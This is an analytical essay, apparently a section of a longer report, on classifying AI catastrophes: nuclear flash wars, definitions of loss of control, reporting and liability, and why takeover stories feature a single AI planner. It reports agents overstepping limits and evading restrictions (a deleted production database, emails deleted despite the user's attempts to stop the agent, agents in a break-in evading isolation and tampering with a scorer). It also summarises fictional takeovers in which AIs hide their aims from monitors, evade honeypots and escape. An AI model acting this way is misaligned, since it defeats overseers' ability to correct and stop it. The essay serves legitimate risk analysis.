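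"No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already help shape what human strategists discuss. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise argues that AI will matter most by affecting how people think about escalation and risk. In peacetime a leader can question such advice at length, but one who has ten minutes and a single AI-written summary is in much the same position as Critch's misinformed team, whatever official policy requires.

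### How far this supports the agentless case

Automated retaliation is the strongest candidate so far for a fast catastrophe without an AI planner. It could be over in less than an hour, and nothing could reverse it. Unlike a market crash or a cloud outage, it could kill many people without a long chain of further failures.

The case is weaker as evidence that a catastrophe needs no planner. The first story is strictly agentless, but people designed the weapons, chose the targets and decided in advance to destroy another country under certain conditions. They hoped those conditions would never arise, but their planning is the reason a malfunction could kill millions. In the second story, people also give the final order and intend the destruction, though they are wrong about the reason for it.

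Neither story requires AI. Oko produced its false alarm in 1983 without any modern AI, and a better system might have recognised the sunlight. AI could therefore lower the frequency of false alarms (f) while raising the probability that leaders launch in response to one (r), because they may act more readily on a warning they trust. If a new system produced a fifth as many false alarms but made leaders ten times as likely to launch in response to one, the risk of war, f × r, would double. Nobody can measure r without a real alarm, although engineers can estimate f from tests.

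## Accident, misalignment, misuse or loss of control

Critch's automatic flash war is an accident with a structural cause. It is also a loss of control, since nobody can stop the missiles. Both descriptions apply because the terms cover different aspects of an event. "Misuse" refers to what a person intended, "accident" and "misalignment" to what went wrong in a system, and "loss of control" to whether anyone can still direct or stop it. An investigator who uses only one of these terms will usually leave out something that matters for preventing the next event.

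### Accident, misuse and structure

In 2019 most writers divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this leaves out structural risk, the idea that Critch later borrowed. Misuse means people use AI unethically, for example by faking a video to disrupt an election. An accident means a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm, while a structural explanation includes an earlier cause, which is how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions.

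Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables meant that European armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped to turn a crisis into a world war. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. (Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.)

One way to distinguish misuse, accidents and structural risks is to ask whose behaviour would have to change to prevent the harm. Changing a malicious person's motives or access could prevent misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer could prevent an accident. If the risk would stay about the same whichever individual behaved differently, the cause is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

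A fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in 2018 fits more than one category. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they were afraid that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Better vision would not have saved the victim, and different engineers under the same pressure might also have turned the brake off.

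The engineers did not intend anyone to die, but they knowingly took a risk, so "accident" seems too generous and "misuse" too harsh. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* put negligent but unintended harm between the two. Rohin Shah, commenting on the same post, thought that "accident" can carry blame when the subject is a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong. If other people understand the word that way, a company has a reason to prefer it. A structural finding should therefore supplement an account of who did what, as it does in the Uber case.

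*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, according to who or what is mainly responsible. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something that conflicts with what people intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would have counted both this and a broken sensor as accidents. The distinction matters because a misaligned agent, unlike a broken sensor, may adapt to a repair. The erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues compared to industrial accidents fall somewhere between the two. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats accidents as something that makes the other risks worse, and says that many documented risks don't fit neatly into any one category.

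### What the definitions of loss of control require

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines "loss of control" as cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". This definition doesn't require the AI to resist. But the chapter that follows considers a narrower set of scenarios, which would require AI systems to use advanced capabilities "in sophisticated ways to undermine oversight measures". A footnote calls this "active" loss of control and sets aside the "passive" kind, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control erodes.

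The previous year's edition required "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this left unclear whether a situation would count if people could regain control only with great difficulty and at great cost. The new wording includes such situations.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which helps developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act, uses a less demanding definition of loss of control. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) quote it in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*: risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The code adds that such risks "may emerge" from deception, self-replication and several other causes. Because it says "may", the definition also allows for causes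 that involve no resistance, and it doesn't require the loss to last.

Stix and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This could count as a loss of control under the EU wording, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it would not count under the Safety Report's wording, because people regained control easily.

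Other definitions fall between these or go further. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps the requirement of "no clear path to regaining control", but includes both "passively ceding control" and AI systems that actively undermine it. In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) described loss of control as a model diverging from its authorised limits until an operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes", so its definition depends on what the operator can do, whatever the model is trying to achieve.

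The broadest legal definition of loss of control is in a bill that the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour joined by "or". One is subverting oversight or shutdown, but a system also qualifies if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The last item mentions harm to humanity, and it is unclear whether this limits the whole list. If it doesn't, the definition covers even a chatbot that answers in English after its user asked for French.

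### Degrees of loss

Stix and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research propose degrees of loss of control instead of a single threshold. They reviewed 130 works on the future of AI and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four leading definitions of loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate what the outcome would cost.

They classify scenarios by severity (how many people are affected and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, and the main example is human extinction. None of the three requires resistance. The trigger can be a misaligned system or what they call a "pure malfunction", and they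 expect malfunctions to continue even if researchers solve alignment.

The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which they adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. They convert costs to a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log(cost in dollars) / log(550 trillion)

The boundary is at 62. Knight Capital's trading loss of $460 million would score about 59, just below it.

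That closeness comes partly from the logarithmic scale, on which a threefold difference in cost is only about three points. A more serious weakness is that the researchers used the same cost estimate for severity and persistence. Their graph therefore can't distinguish an expensive event that ends within an hour from an equally expensive one that people struggle for months to stop, and anyone assessing fast catastrophes needs that distinction. The researchers acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that the boundaries are not exact.

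### The argument for a narrow definition

The best reason to reserve the term "loss of control" for systems that resist correction is that responders have to handle them differently. If engineers switch off a runaway program, they can usually assume it is off. An agent that resists may have copied itself elsewhere or falsified its records, so engineers have to check every sign that the shutdown worked, using a method the agent couldn't have influenced.

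A looser definition could also make people pay less attention to serious cases. Stix and colleagues worry about "crying wolf", where people apply the term to minor events until others dismiss the whole idea as speculative. If the same term covers a deleted database and the permanent subjugation of humanity, officials who have read many reports of minor events may be slow to read one about a serious event.

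*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes reserving the term "loss of control" for catastrophic or existential risks, on the grounds that these merit different treatment and urgency. This restricts the term by severity, which is easy to confuse with restricting it by whether a system resists human control. An automatic missile system could kill millions without resisting anyone, while a coding agent could disable its monitor to finish a spreadsheet. A definition that requires both resistance and catastrophe excludes both cases.

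### The argument for a broad one

A missile is just as dangerous to the people in its path whether or not the launch system had a goal. Barrett and colleagues give a more technical version of this argument, using an approach to accidents developed by Nancy Leveson, one of the engineers who thought Perrow too pessimistic. In this approach, an engineer sets out the limits within which a system is safe, and control has been lost whenever the system goes outside them. Barrett and colleagues stress that every AI in a system "might be operating exactly as it was trained" and the system could still become dangerous. Darius and colleagues likewise hold that good behaviour by each part does not guarantee a good result for the whole, so an assessor has to judge the whole.

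Other industries already use "loss of control" without implying that a vehicle is resisting its operator. In aviation it can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in road safety that a car has begun to spin away from the path its driver intended.

The narrow definition is also hard to apply during an incident. Responders can usually tell whether their attempts to stop a system are working, but learning why it is behaving as it is may take much longer. In the Hugging Face case, investigators who had access to OpenAI's records for six days reached only a rough account of the agents' motives. If emergency procedures began only once someone had established that a system was resisting, a fast event would be over before they started.

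In an emergency, it seems people should treat a process as out of control when they can't direct or halt it in time. They can call the loss of control "active" later if they find evidence that a system worked against them. The narrow definition remains useful for research and for choosing a long-term remedy.

However, the usual division of loss of control into active and passive leaves out cases where a system acts faster than people can respond. In an active loss of control the AI undermines oversight, and in a passive one people gradually give oversight up. Knight Capital's staff were watching their system and trying to stop it, and the system did nothing to hinder them. They lost control because it was faster than they were and they didn't understand the fault. Many of the agentless disasters considered here are of this kind, so a full classification needs a category for them.

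### Losing control and being unable to recover

The Safety Report's criterion is how hard it would be to regain control, which is different from how hard it would be to repair the damage. If a launch system fired all its missiles because of a false alarm, people could easily switch it off and be back in full control of it within an hour of the alarm. On a literal reading, that might not count as a loss of control.

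Stix and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking whether people can interrupt the harm once it has started. They compare this to stopping a row of dominoes as it falls, rather than standing the fallen ones up again. The launch would score very high for difficulty of interruption, because nobody can call the missiles back. An assessor should record separately when people regained control of the system and what they still couldn't restore.

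### Questions for classifying a case

1. Did a person intend the harm? If so, it is misuse, even if the AI also malfunctioned.
2. Did a system do something that its makers and operators did not intend? If it broke down or followed a faulty rule, call that an accident. If it was pursuing an unwanted goal, call it misalignment. Changing what the behaviour achieves, in a copy of the system, helps to tell these apart.
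3. Would a similar event have been about as likely with other people or other systems in the same position? If so, there is a structural cause as well.
4. Could anyone direct, correct or stop the process before it did serious harm? If not, it is a loss of control in the broad sense, and the assessor should note whether speed, reliance or resistance was the reason.
5. Did any system work against the attempt to correct it? Only then is the loss of control active.
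6. What would it have cost to regain control, and what damage would have remained?

The answers to the first three questions don't determine the answers to the others. A person who means to cause harm can lose control of the tool, and a misaligned system may be easy to stop. The next table applies the questions to four cases. The third is Critch's first flash war, in which retaliation is automatic, and the fourth assumes that someone makes and uses a poison that a design tool suggested.

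| Case | Did a person intend the harm? | What went wrong in the systems? | Is there a structural cause? | Could people stop it in time? | Did a system work against correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash, 2010 | No, apart from a spoofer seeking a small profit | Programs mostly worked as written, but amplified one another's effects | Yes: a fragile market and very fast trading | Mostly: an automatic pause probably ended the futures crash | No |
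| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | No, though the agents intended the break-in | Misaligned agents, impossible tasks and weak isolation | Partly: many copies of one model faced the same problem | Not for several days | Yes: agents evaded restrictions and tried to deceive the scorer |
| Flash war | They planned the retaliation, but not this war | A false alarm | Yes: each side deters the other with automatic threats | No | No |
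| Toxic-design tool | Yes | Nothing: it did what the user asked | Possibly, if competition discourages checks on users | Often, because making the poison takes time | No |

Of the four cases, only the last is mainly misuse. The Hugging Face entry depends on what counts as correction. The agents bypassed their isolation and tried to tamper with the scorer, which is enough to call their behaviour active evasion. There is less evidence that they tried to stop OpenAI from ending their runs, so an assessor who reserves "active" for resistance to shutdown could reasonably answer no.

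### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition | Must the AI resist? | Flash Crash | Hugging Face | Flash war | Toxic-design tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not in the definition, but yes in the scenarios it analyses | No | No | Arguable, and only if general-purpose AI is involved | No |
| EU code, from the European Commission | No | No | Yes | Only if general-purpose AI is involved | No |
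| *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* | No | No | No | Arguable, and only if the systems count as advanced AI | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | No | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Arguable |
| Safety limits, from Barrett and colleagues | No | Yes, for some minutes | Yes | Yes | Depends on where the system ends |
| Degrees, from Stix and colleagues | No | At most a Deviation | Probably a Deviation | Bounded or Strict | No |

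These are interpretations of the wording, since no court or regulator has ruled on the cases. The Hugging Face case best shows how the definitions differ. It meets the EU definition because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents, but not the Safety Report's, because OpenAI could end the agents' runs without extreme cost once it understood what they were doing.

The Safety Report and the EU code both deal with general-purpose AI, and a missile-warning system that recognises only rocket launches isn't general-purpose. The flash war, the deadliest of the four events, might therefore not count as a loss of control under either text, regardless of whether the system resisted human control. That limit may be sensible for the EU code, which regulates the companies that make general-purpose models, but it would be a mistake to assume that it covers every way automated systems can escape human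 control.

The Hawley–Blumenthal wording has the opposite problem. If a company designs a tool to find medicines and a user has it search for poisons, the tool arguably operates beyond the scope its designers intended. But the user fully controls the tool, so calling this a loss of control would obscure who is responsible.

Barrett and colleagues' approach covers the widest range of events, but so far their framework deals only with a simple system that has one controller. They leave systems with several AI agents and systems with nobody in overall charge for later work. The agents in the Hugging Face attack and the traders in the Flash Crash had nobody in overall charge.

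### Reporting duties

Under the EU code, a developer can usually report an incident before deciding what to call it, because the deadlines depend on the kind of harm. A company that has signed the code has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death. It has 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

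The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and the duty to report applies even if the model led to the harm only indirectly. The first report has to describe the chain of events. The root-cause analysis can follow in updates, due at least every four weeks, or in a final report, due within 60 days of resolving the incident. This order is sensible because a company can't delay the first report by arguing over whether its model was misaligned or merely broken.

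A signatory in OpenAI's position in July 2026 would have connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July and had to report it by the 25th. That is two weeks after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face machine. A company that monitors its systems poorly would also have a later deadline, because it would discover the incident later. Such reports can help prevent the next incident, but they come far too late to help stop a fast one.

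The code is voluntary, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It also asks companies to assess and reduce the risk of loss of control in advance, and the definition matters more for that task. A company that thinks only of a model resisting control will test whether its model deceives people or evades shutdown, while one that uses the broad meaning would also measure how long its staff take to stop a thousand ordinary agents.

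A developer's duties in California can depend on how an incident is classified. Stix and colleagues report that the state's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced models should identify, respond to and report. A company that loses control of a model therefore has to decide whether the event meets the description.

The label can also determine which public body pays attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the mandate of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Both could take an interest in an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but for different reasons. The paper finds loss-of-control scenarios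 only weakly plausible, and recommends clearer concepts so that governments neither overreact nor do nothing. Its finding about plausibility concerns agentic general-purpose AI, so it isn't evidence that automated retaliation is safe.

### Liability

A court can hold a company liable for an accident caused by carelessness without finding that anybody meant harm. Regulators can also punish a company for lacking a safeguard, as the SEC did when it penalised Knight Capital over its controls. Liability therefore often depends more on what a company knew and which precautions it skipped than on whether its software had a goal.

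Interacting systems make this harder. The Safety Report warns that when several agents are involved, it may be difficult to identify when and how a failure occurred. If a hundred firms' agents each sell a reasonable number of shares and the market collapses, a court might find no careless act to punish. It would then be accurate to call the collapse "structural", but the people who lost money would bear the losses unless lawmakers had already made someone responsible, such as the exchange or the brokers.

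In a case of misuse, at least the user can be taken to court. But the user's guilt doesn't clear the company that supplied the tool if the company knew about the danger and made no effort to control access.

### Choosing a remedy

Retraining a model makes sense when the model would do the same thing again in another setting. OpenAI's agents are an example, because erasing their message board didn't remove the habits that had produced it. Retraining wouldn't have prevented the Flash Crash, because the fund's selling program followed its rule correctly.

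When the harm comes from what systems can reach, the remedy is to limit their connections. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where people deploy an AI system, what resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. They suggest giving a system the fewest permissions its task requires. An assessor can do this without knowing whether the next failure will come from a misaligned goal or a malfunction, so it suits cases where the cause is in dispute. Restricting permissions also limits what a malicious user could do with the system.

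If each organisation would still be under pressure to take the same risk after replacing its staff or software, incentives have to change. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that within a country, legislatures, agencies and courts can impose a rule on every competitor at once, although regulators often lack the money and expertise to do this well. No comparable authority exists between countries, so rivals would have to agree to give up automatic retaliation.

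Most serious cases call for more than one remedy. It is usually best to halt the system and cut its connections first, since that helps whatever the cause, and to decide about retraining or new rules after an investigation. The law gives only limited support for halting a system quickly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that an organisation that learns of harm from an AI system it uses must suspend its own use and notify the provider and the authorities, but cannot stop the system from running elsewhere. A hospital that discovered a dangerous fault could protect its own patients within minutes, while every other hospital with the same software waited for the provider to act.

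## Why takeover stories usually have a single planner

Critch's flash wars begin with a malfunction, but in most well-known stories about AI taking over the world, one system, or a line of systems with a common aim, plans the takeover and carries it out. If writers include this planner because nothing else could produce the same outcome, the stories are some evidence that a fast catastrophe requires one. They are much weaker evidence if writers include it because of how they define a takeover, or because they want to persuade a sceptical reader.

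### Who plans, and what the plan must achieve

The most detailed of these stories is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). A fictional company, OpenBrain, builds Agent-4, an AI whose goals are knowledge and influence and which cares almost nothing for what people want. About 300,000 copies of it do the company's research, and they design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 while appearing to serve OpenBrain. Agent-5 wins the US government's trust, and in 2029 it and its Chinese rival arrange for a joint system, Consensus-1, to replace them. Officials believe Consensus-1 will look after both countries, but it inherits the two AIs' aims, and in mid-2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. For this to work, the AIs must hide their aims from the company's monitors, pass them on to each new system, gain officials' trust and build enough robots to manage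 without people.

The planner here is a collective of Agent-4 copies. An individual copy doesn't mind being shut down, because that happens all the time in ordinary work, but the group acts to preserve itself. An investigator who tested only one copy would therefore find no survival goal.

In Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), nobody sets out to build a planner. A researcher runs an overnight evolutionary search that keeps the programs with the most reward. By 3 a.m. one of them has formed an idea of itself as an agent in the world. It reads about a fictional paperclip-making AI called Clippy, notices the resemblance, and works out that seizing control of its own reward would bring it far more than doing its tasks. It then has to escape through a badly written website, steal money, rent computers, take over about a billion devices and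 keep people too confused to switch them off, all of which it does in under a month.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes a company called Galvanic and its AI, Sable, which has strange preferences that nobody intended. Sable remembers what it learns and performs better the more machines it runs on, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sable must get past Galvanic's AI supervisors, escape, and expand before anyone can stop it.

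Kendiukhov (2026), in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), compares several such stories, including Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. He finds that the same devices recur: the AI hides behind normal behaviour, uses people to get around physical obstacles, makes many copies of itself, and turns to biotechnology or nanotechnology near the end. Hiding and using people both involve choosing actions for their later results, as a planner does. In one story on his list, though, the planner is the chief executive of an AI company.

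### What the definition explains

Clarke and Martin's definition of "takeover" requires AI systems with goals, which explains part of the pattern. But the definition allows any number of systems and doesn't require a plot to take over, so it can't explain why there is usually one planner.

The demands of storytelling explain little about why *AI 2027* has a single planner. Its writers say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last, then scrapped the result and started again. The planner came from their forecast of what companies would build.

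### Writing for sceptics

Kendiukhov suggests that many takeover stories are aimed at readers who doubt that AI could defeat competent people. Their writers therefore make the defenders reasonably competent, so the AI has to be very capable to beat them. He would like more stories about a moderately intelligent AI and a civilisation that responds badly.

Yudkowsky and Soares confirm this reasoning in *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?*, on the book's website. If the company had taken no precautions, they explain, readers might have thought Sable succeeded only because the authors were cynical about AI companies. So they gave the company AI supervisors and "honeypots", traps that tempt a system to misbehave while someone is watching. They expect the most reckless real companies to be much less careful than Galvanic. Galvanic is still not careful enough, since it carries on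 despite warning signs, which *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* calls "in a sense, the point of no return".

This explanation fits *AI 2027* less well. OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4 working against them, and a committee votes 6–4 to keep using it anyway. A commenter on Kendiukhov's post reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the story's authors, doesn't consider the US government in it competent. The authors also say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. Branwen's defenders vary in competence. A carefully built government AI detects the attack and tells its managers to shut everything down, but the managers lack the authority and run the AI again to check.

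A writer's wish to persuade partly explains why the planners are so brilliant, but not why the less impressive defenders in these other stories also face a planner.

### Too many steps for chance

A better explanation is that these takeovers have many steps, all of which have to succeed. Suppose there are ten steps, and each attempt at a step has an independent 80% chance of success. With one attempt per step, the whole sequence succeeds only 11% of the time. A planner that can try up to three different methods at each step succeeds 92% of the time.

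Those figures assume that failed attempts have no consequences. If each failure has a 10% chance of exposing the planner and ending the plan, the overall chance of success falls to 74%. If the risk of exposure is 50%, it falls to about 30%. This helps explain why the fictional AIs take such trouble to hide, since staying hidden allows them to try again.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II* that each choice in a scenario may look plausible, but a few choices are enough to make that exact path very unlikely. The outcome can still be easier to predict than the path if many paths lead to it. *AI 2027* compares the problem to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A weaker player can expect to lose without knowing how.

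This is a reason to include a planner only in catastrophes with many steps. Critch's automatic war needs only a false alarm. Adding a planner also doesn't remove the coincidences needed to create it. In Branwen's story, the search happens to find an unusually good design while the researcher happens to be asleep.

### Looking for the worst opponent

People who work in security usually ask what the most capable attacker could do. If a safeguard holds against that attacker, it should also hold against weaker ones. A writer who thinks this way will choose a planner even if other failures are more common, because the story is meant to test the defences.

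The method doesn't measure how likely such an attacker is. It can also miss accidents, because an accident is a different kind of problem from a weak attacker. A honeypot may catch a system that is waiting for a chance to misbehave, but it wouldn't have detected the conflict between Amazon's two DNS programs.

Some defences work whether or not a catastrophe involves a goal-directed AI. *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* suggests checking orders for synthetic DNA and greatly improving internet security, which could also stop a human attacker or a worm with no goals.

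### Convenience and forecasting

A single planner also makes a story easier to follow. The book's website says its authors chose their setup because it was "plausible and easy to write". *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that they also slowed Sable's expansion because a faster one would have felt less plausible to readers, though the authors think real events could move that quickly.

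Writers may also include a planner because they expect one. The company in Branwen's story trains agents because they are more useful to it than tools, and real companies make the same choice. The number of planners depends on a separate forecast about competition. By early 2026 several companies were close to the lead, so the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gave OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind. More companies might therefore produce a planner, but the story is still about AIs competing for control.

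### Stories without a mastermind

In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research replaces the planner with a race. At least three developers are within six months of one another when AI becomes able to transform the economy. Over the next six months to three years they move on to superintelligence, which nobody knows how to control reliably. Each company and government behaves plausibly given its incentives and the time pressure. They fail to coordinate, and something goes irreversibly wrong. Hobbhahn compares the mood to the Cold War combined with the confusion at the start of the First World War. (This is his median scenario for a catastrophe. He also thinks that AI development could go very well.)

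A takeover plan fails if any step fails, but any one of several separate hazards could be enough to cause a catastrophe. Hobbhahn lists five: war, misuse, a power grab by a company, a power grab by a country, and a rogue AI. If each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 41%.

The chaos explains why nobody prevents the catastrophe, but in four of the five cases on the list, a person or an AI still plans it. Somebody has to decide on the misuse and on each power grab, and the rogue AI decides to take control. Only the war could happen without anyone planning it. Hobbhahn also mentions a deceptive AI that would encourage everyone to race.

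Kendiukhov's account relies on human incompetence rather than a brilliant AI. In his examples, a government orders a company to switch off its safety filters, a company rejects a safety technique because it would raise costs by 2%, and officials play down early warnings even after people have died. He supports this with real incidents, such as a training run that rewarded the worst text while the researchers slept. In another incident, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab connected an AI agent to her email. It began deleting messages and continued despite her attempts to stop it, so she had to run to her computer.

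These incidents are good evidence that people make simple mistakes with AI, but none came close to a catastrophe. In the disaster Kendiukhov describes at greatest length, AIs slightly above human level work with human sympathisers on a "supervirus", partly in public, and nobody with enough power intervenes. The AIs and their helpers are still planners, but they need less skill and secrecy than Agent-5 because their opponents are less competent.

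One commenter linked Honnibal's "clownpocalypse" as a similar idea. Another doubted that low-competence failures would kill everyone, because AI research depends on a lot of things working. This commenter instead described an "internet kessler syndrome", named after the chain of collisions that could fill an orbit with debris. In this scenario, AI fills the internet with scams, viruses and faulty code until it is almost unusable. Chip production mostly stops, people go back to paper, and AI development more or less ends.

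Of these stories, this one comes closest to an agentless disaster, because nobody plans the collapse, even though scammers plan their own frauds. The collapse also limits itself, much as the Slammer worm did. The damage could last for decades and still leave most people alive.

### Removing the planner from *AI 2027*

Removing the planner from a takeover story can show what the planner contributes. Suppose every AI in the race ending of *AI 2027* keeps its skills and does the work people give it, but none hides its aims or tries to gain power. OpenBrain, the rivalry with China and the officials stay the same.

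| Step in the story | Without a planner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 | Still happens | China is only two months behind, and there are fewer warnings to ignore |
| Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4 | Fails | OpenBrain still gets a successor, but nothing gives it this aim |
| Government and the armed forces come to rely on AI | Still happens | It is useful, and officials want it |
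| Both countries rush to build new weapons | Needs another cause | In the story, the AIs on each side exaggerate the threat |
| Robot factories multiply | Still happens, perhaps more slowly | Investors and armed forces want them |
| The American and Chinese AIs agree to a false peace | Fails | They have no common interest against people |
| Factories spread into places where people live | Needs another cause | In the story, Consensus-1 controls governments and the media |
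| Biological weapons kill nearly everyone, and drones kill the survivors | Fails | Nothing chooses to do this |

Much of the takeover story in *AI 2027* would work without a single planner. According to its summary, persuading people to deploy the AI widely was not very difficult because they already wanted to. But the AI, Agent-5, also keeps its oversight committee from seeing evidence that would lead the committee to stop. Without that interference, the system's ordinary mistakes would come to light, and some officials would probably want to slow down.

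The story already contains a possible unplanned cause of the arms build-up. An earlier model, Agent-3, tends to tell people what they want to hear. An AI adviser with this tendency could exaggerate a threat to a general who already feared it. The general's response would alarm the other country, whose own adviser would exaggerate the threat in turn, and each round of weapons would give the next adviser stronger evidence of a threat. This amplifying feedback loop doesn't require either adviser to want a war.

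For the factories, competition between countries could replace the AI's control of governments, as it does in Critch's Production Web. That would probably take longer, and people losing their homes would have more chance to resist.

The killing is much harder to explain without a planner. In the story, the weapons spread silently until almost everyone is infected, then Consensus-1 triggers them and drones hunt for survivors. A laboratory accident might release one pathogen, but nothing would delay its effects until almost everyone was infected, and no drones would follow. A person could release a pathogen deliberately, but that person would then be the planner.

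Removing the planner also changes how much time people have to respond. In AI 2027, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control, but the AI's attack comes about two and a half years later. Most people think all is well in the meantime, because the AI waits until it is almost certain to win. Without a planner, nothing would deliberately delay the harm, so some effects would probably appear early, when people could still respond to them.

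The ending of *AI 2027* needs a planner, but the altered story could still end in a different catastrophe. By 2028 two heavily armed rivals have begun taking people out of military decisions, and a false alarm could start a war like Critch's. That war might come at any time and would leave no AI in charge, and its death toll would depend on the weapons each side had connected.

### Two mistakes in writing a scenario

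The first mistake is to add a planner to hide a gap in the mechanism. A writer who can't explain how an AI would get from one stage to the next may just say that it is clever enough to find a way. Branwen's story does this in places. Late in the story, Clippy has swarms of tiny machines that consume people, but Branwen says little about how it makes the first ones. Great intelligence is a good reason to expect an AI to find a solution if one exists, but it doesn't show that one exists. *AI 2027* describes each step because its writers thought the project would lose much of its value if they merely claimed that the AI's intelligence would find it a route to victory. A writer can check for the mistake by naming the method, equipment and time a step would take, and asking what could make it fail.

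The opposite mistake is to remove the planner while still relying on its ability to adapt. A story might describe a disaster as an accident, then have the software move to new servers just before people block the old ones. Branwen makes fun of a version of this near the end of his story, when the narrator insists that Clippy only "fake-plans", then adds that the deaths are real. Calling it fake planning makes no difference, because Clippy has spent the whole story anticipating what people will do and acting first.

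A writer can check whether a supposed accident still has an AI planner by marking every point where the disaster changes course because of something people did or were about to do. Each change needs a cause. It could be a fixed rule reacting to a signal its designers expected, selection leaving behind whatever survived the last countermeasure, or a person directing a tool. If none of these could explain one of the changes, the scenario still has an AI planner.
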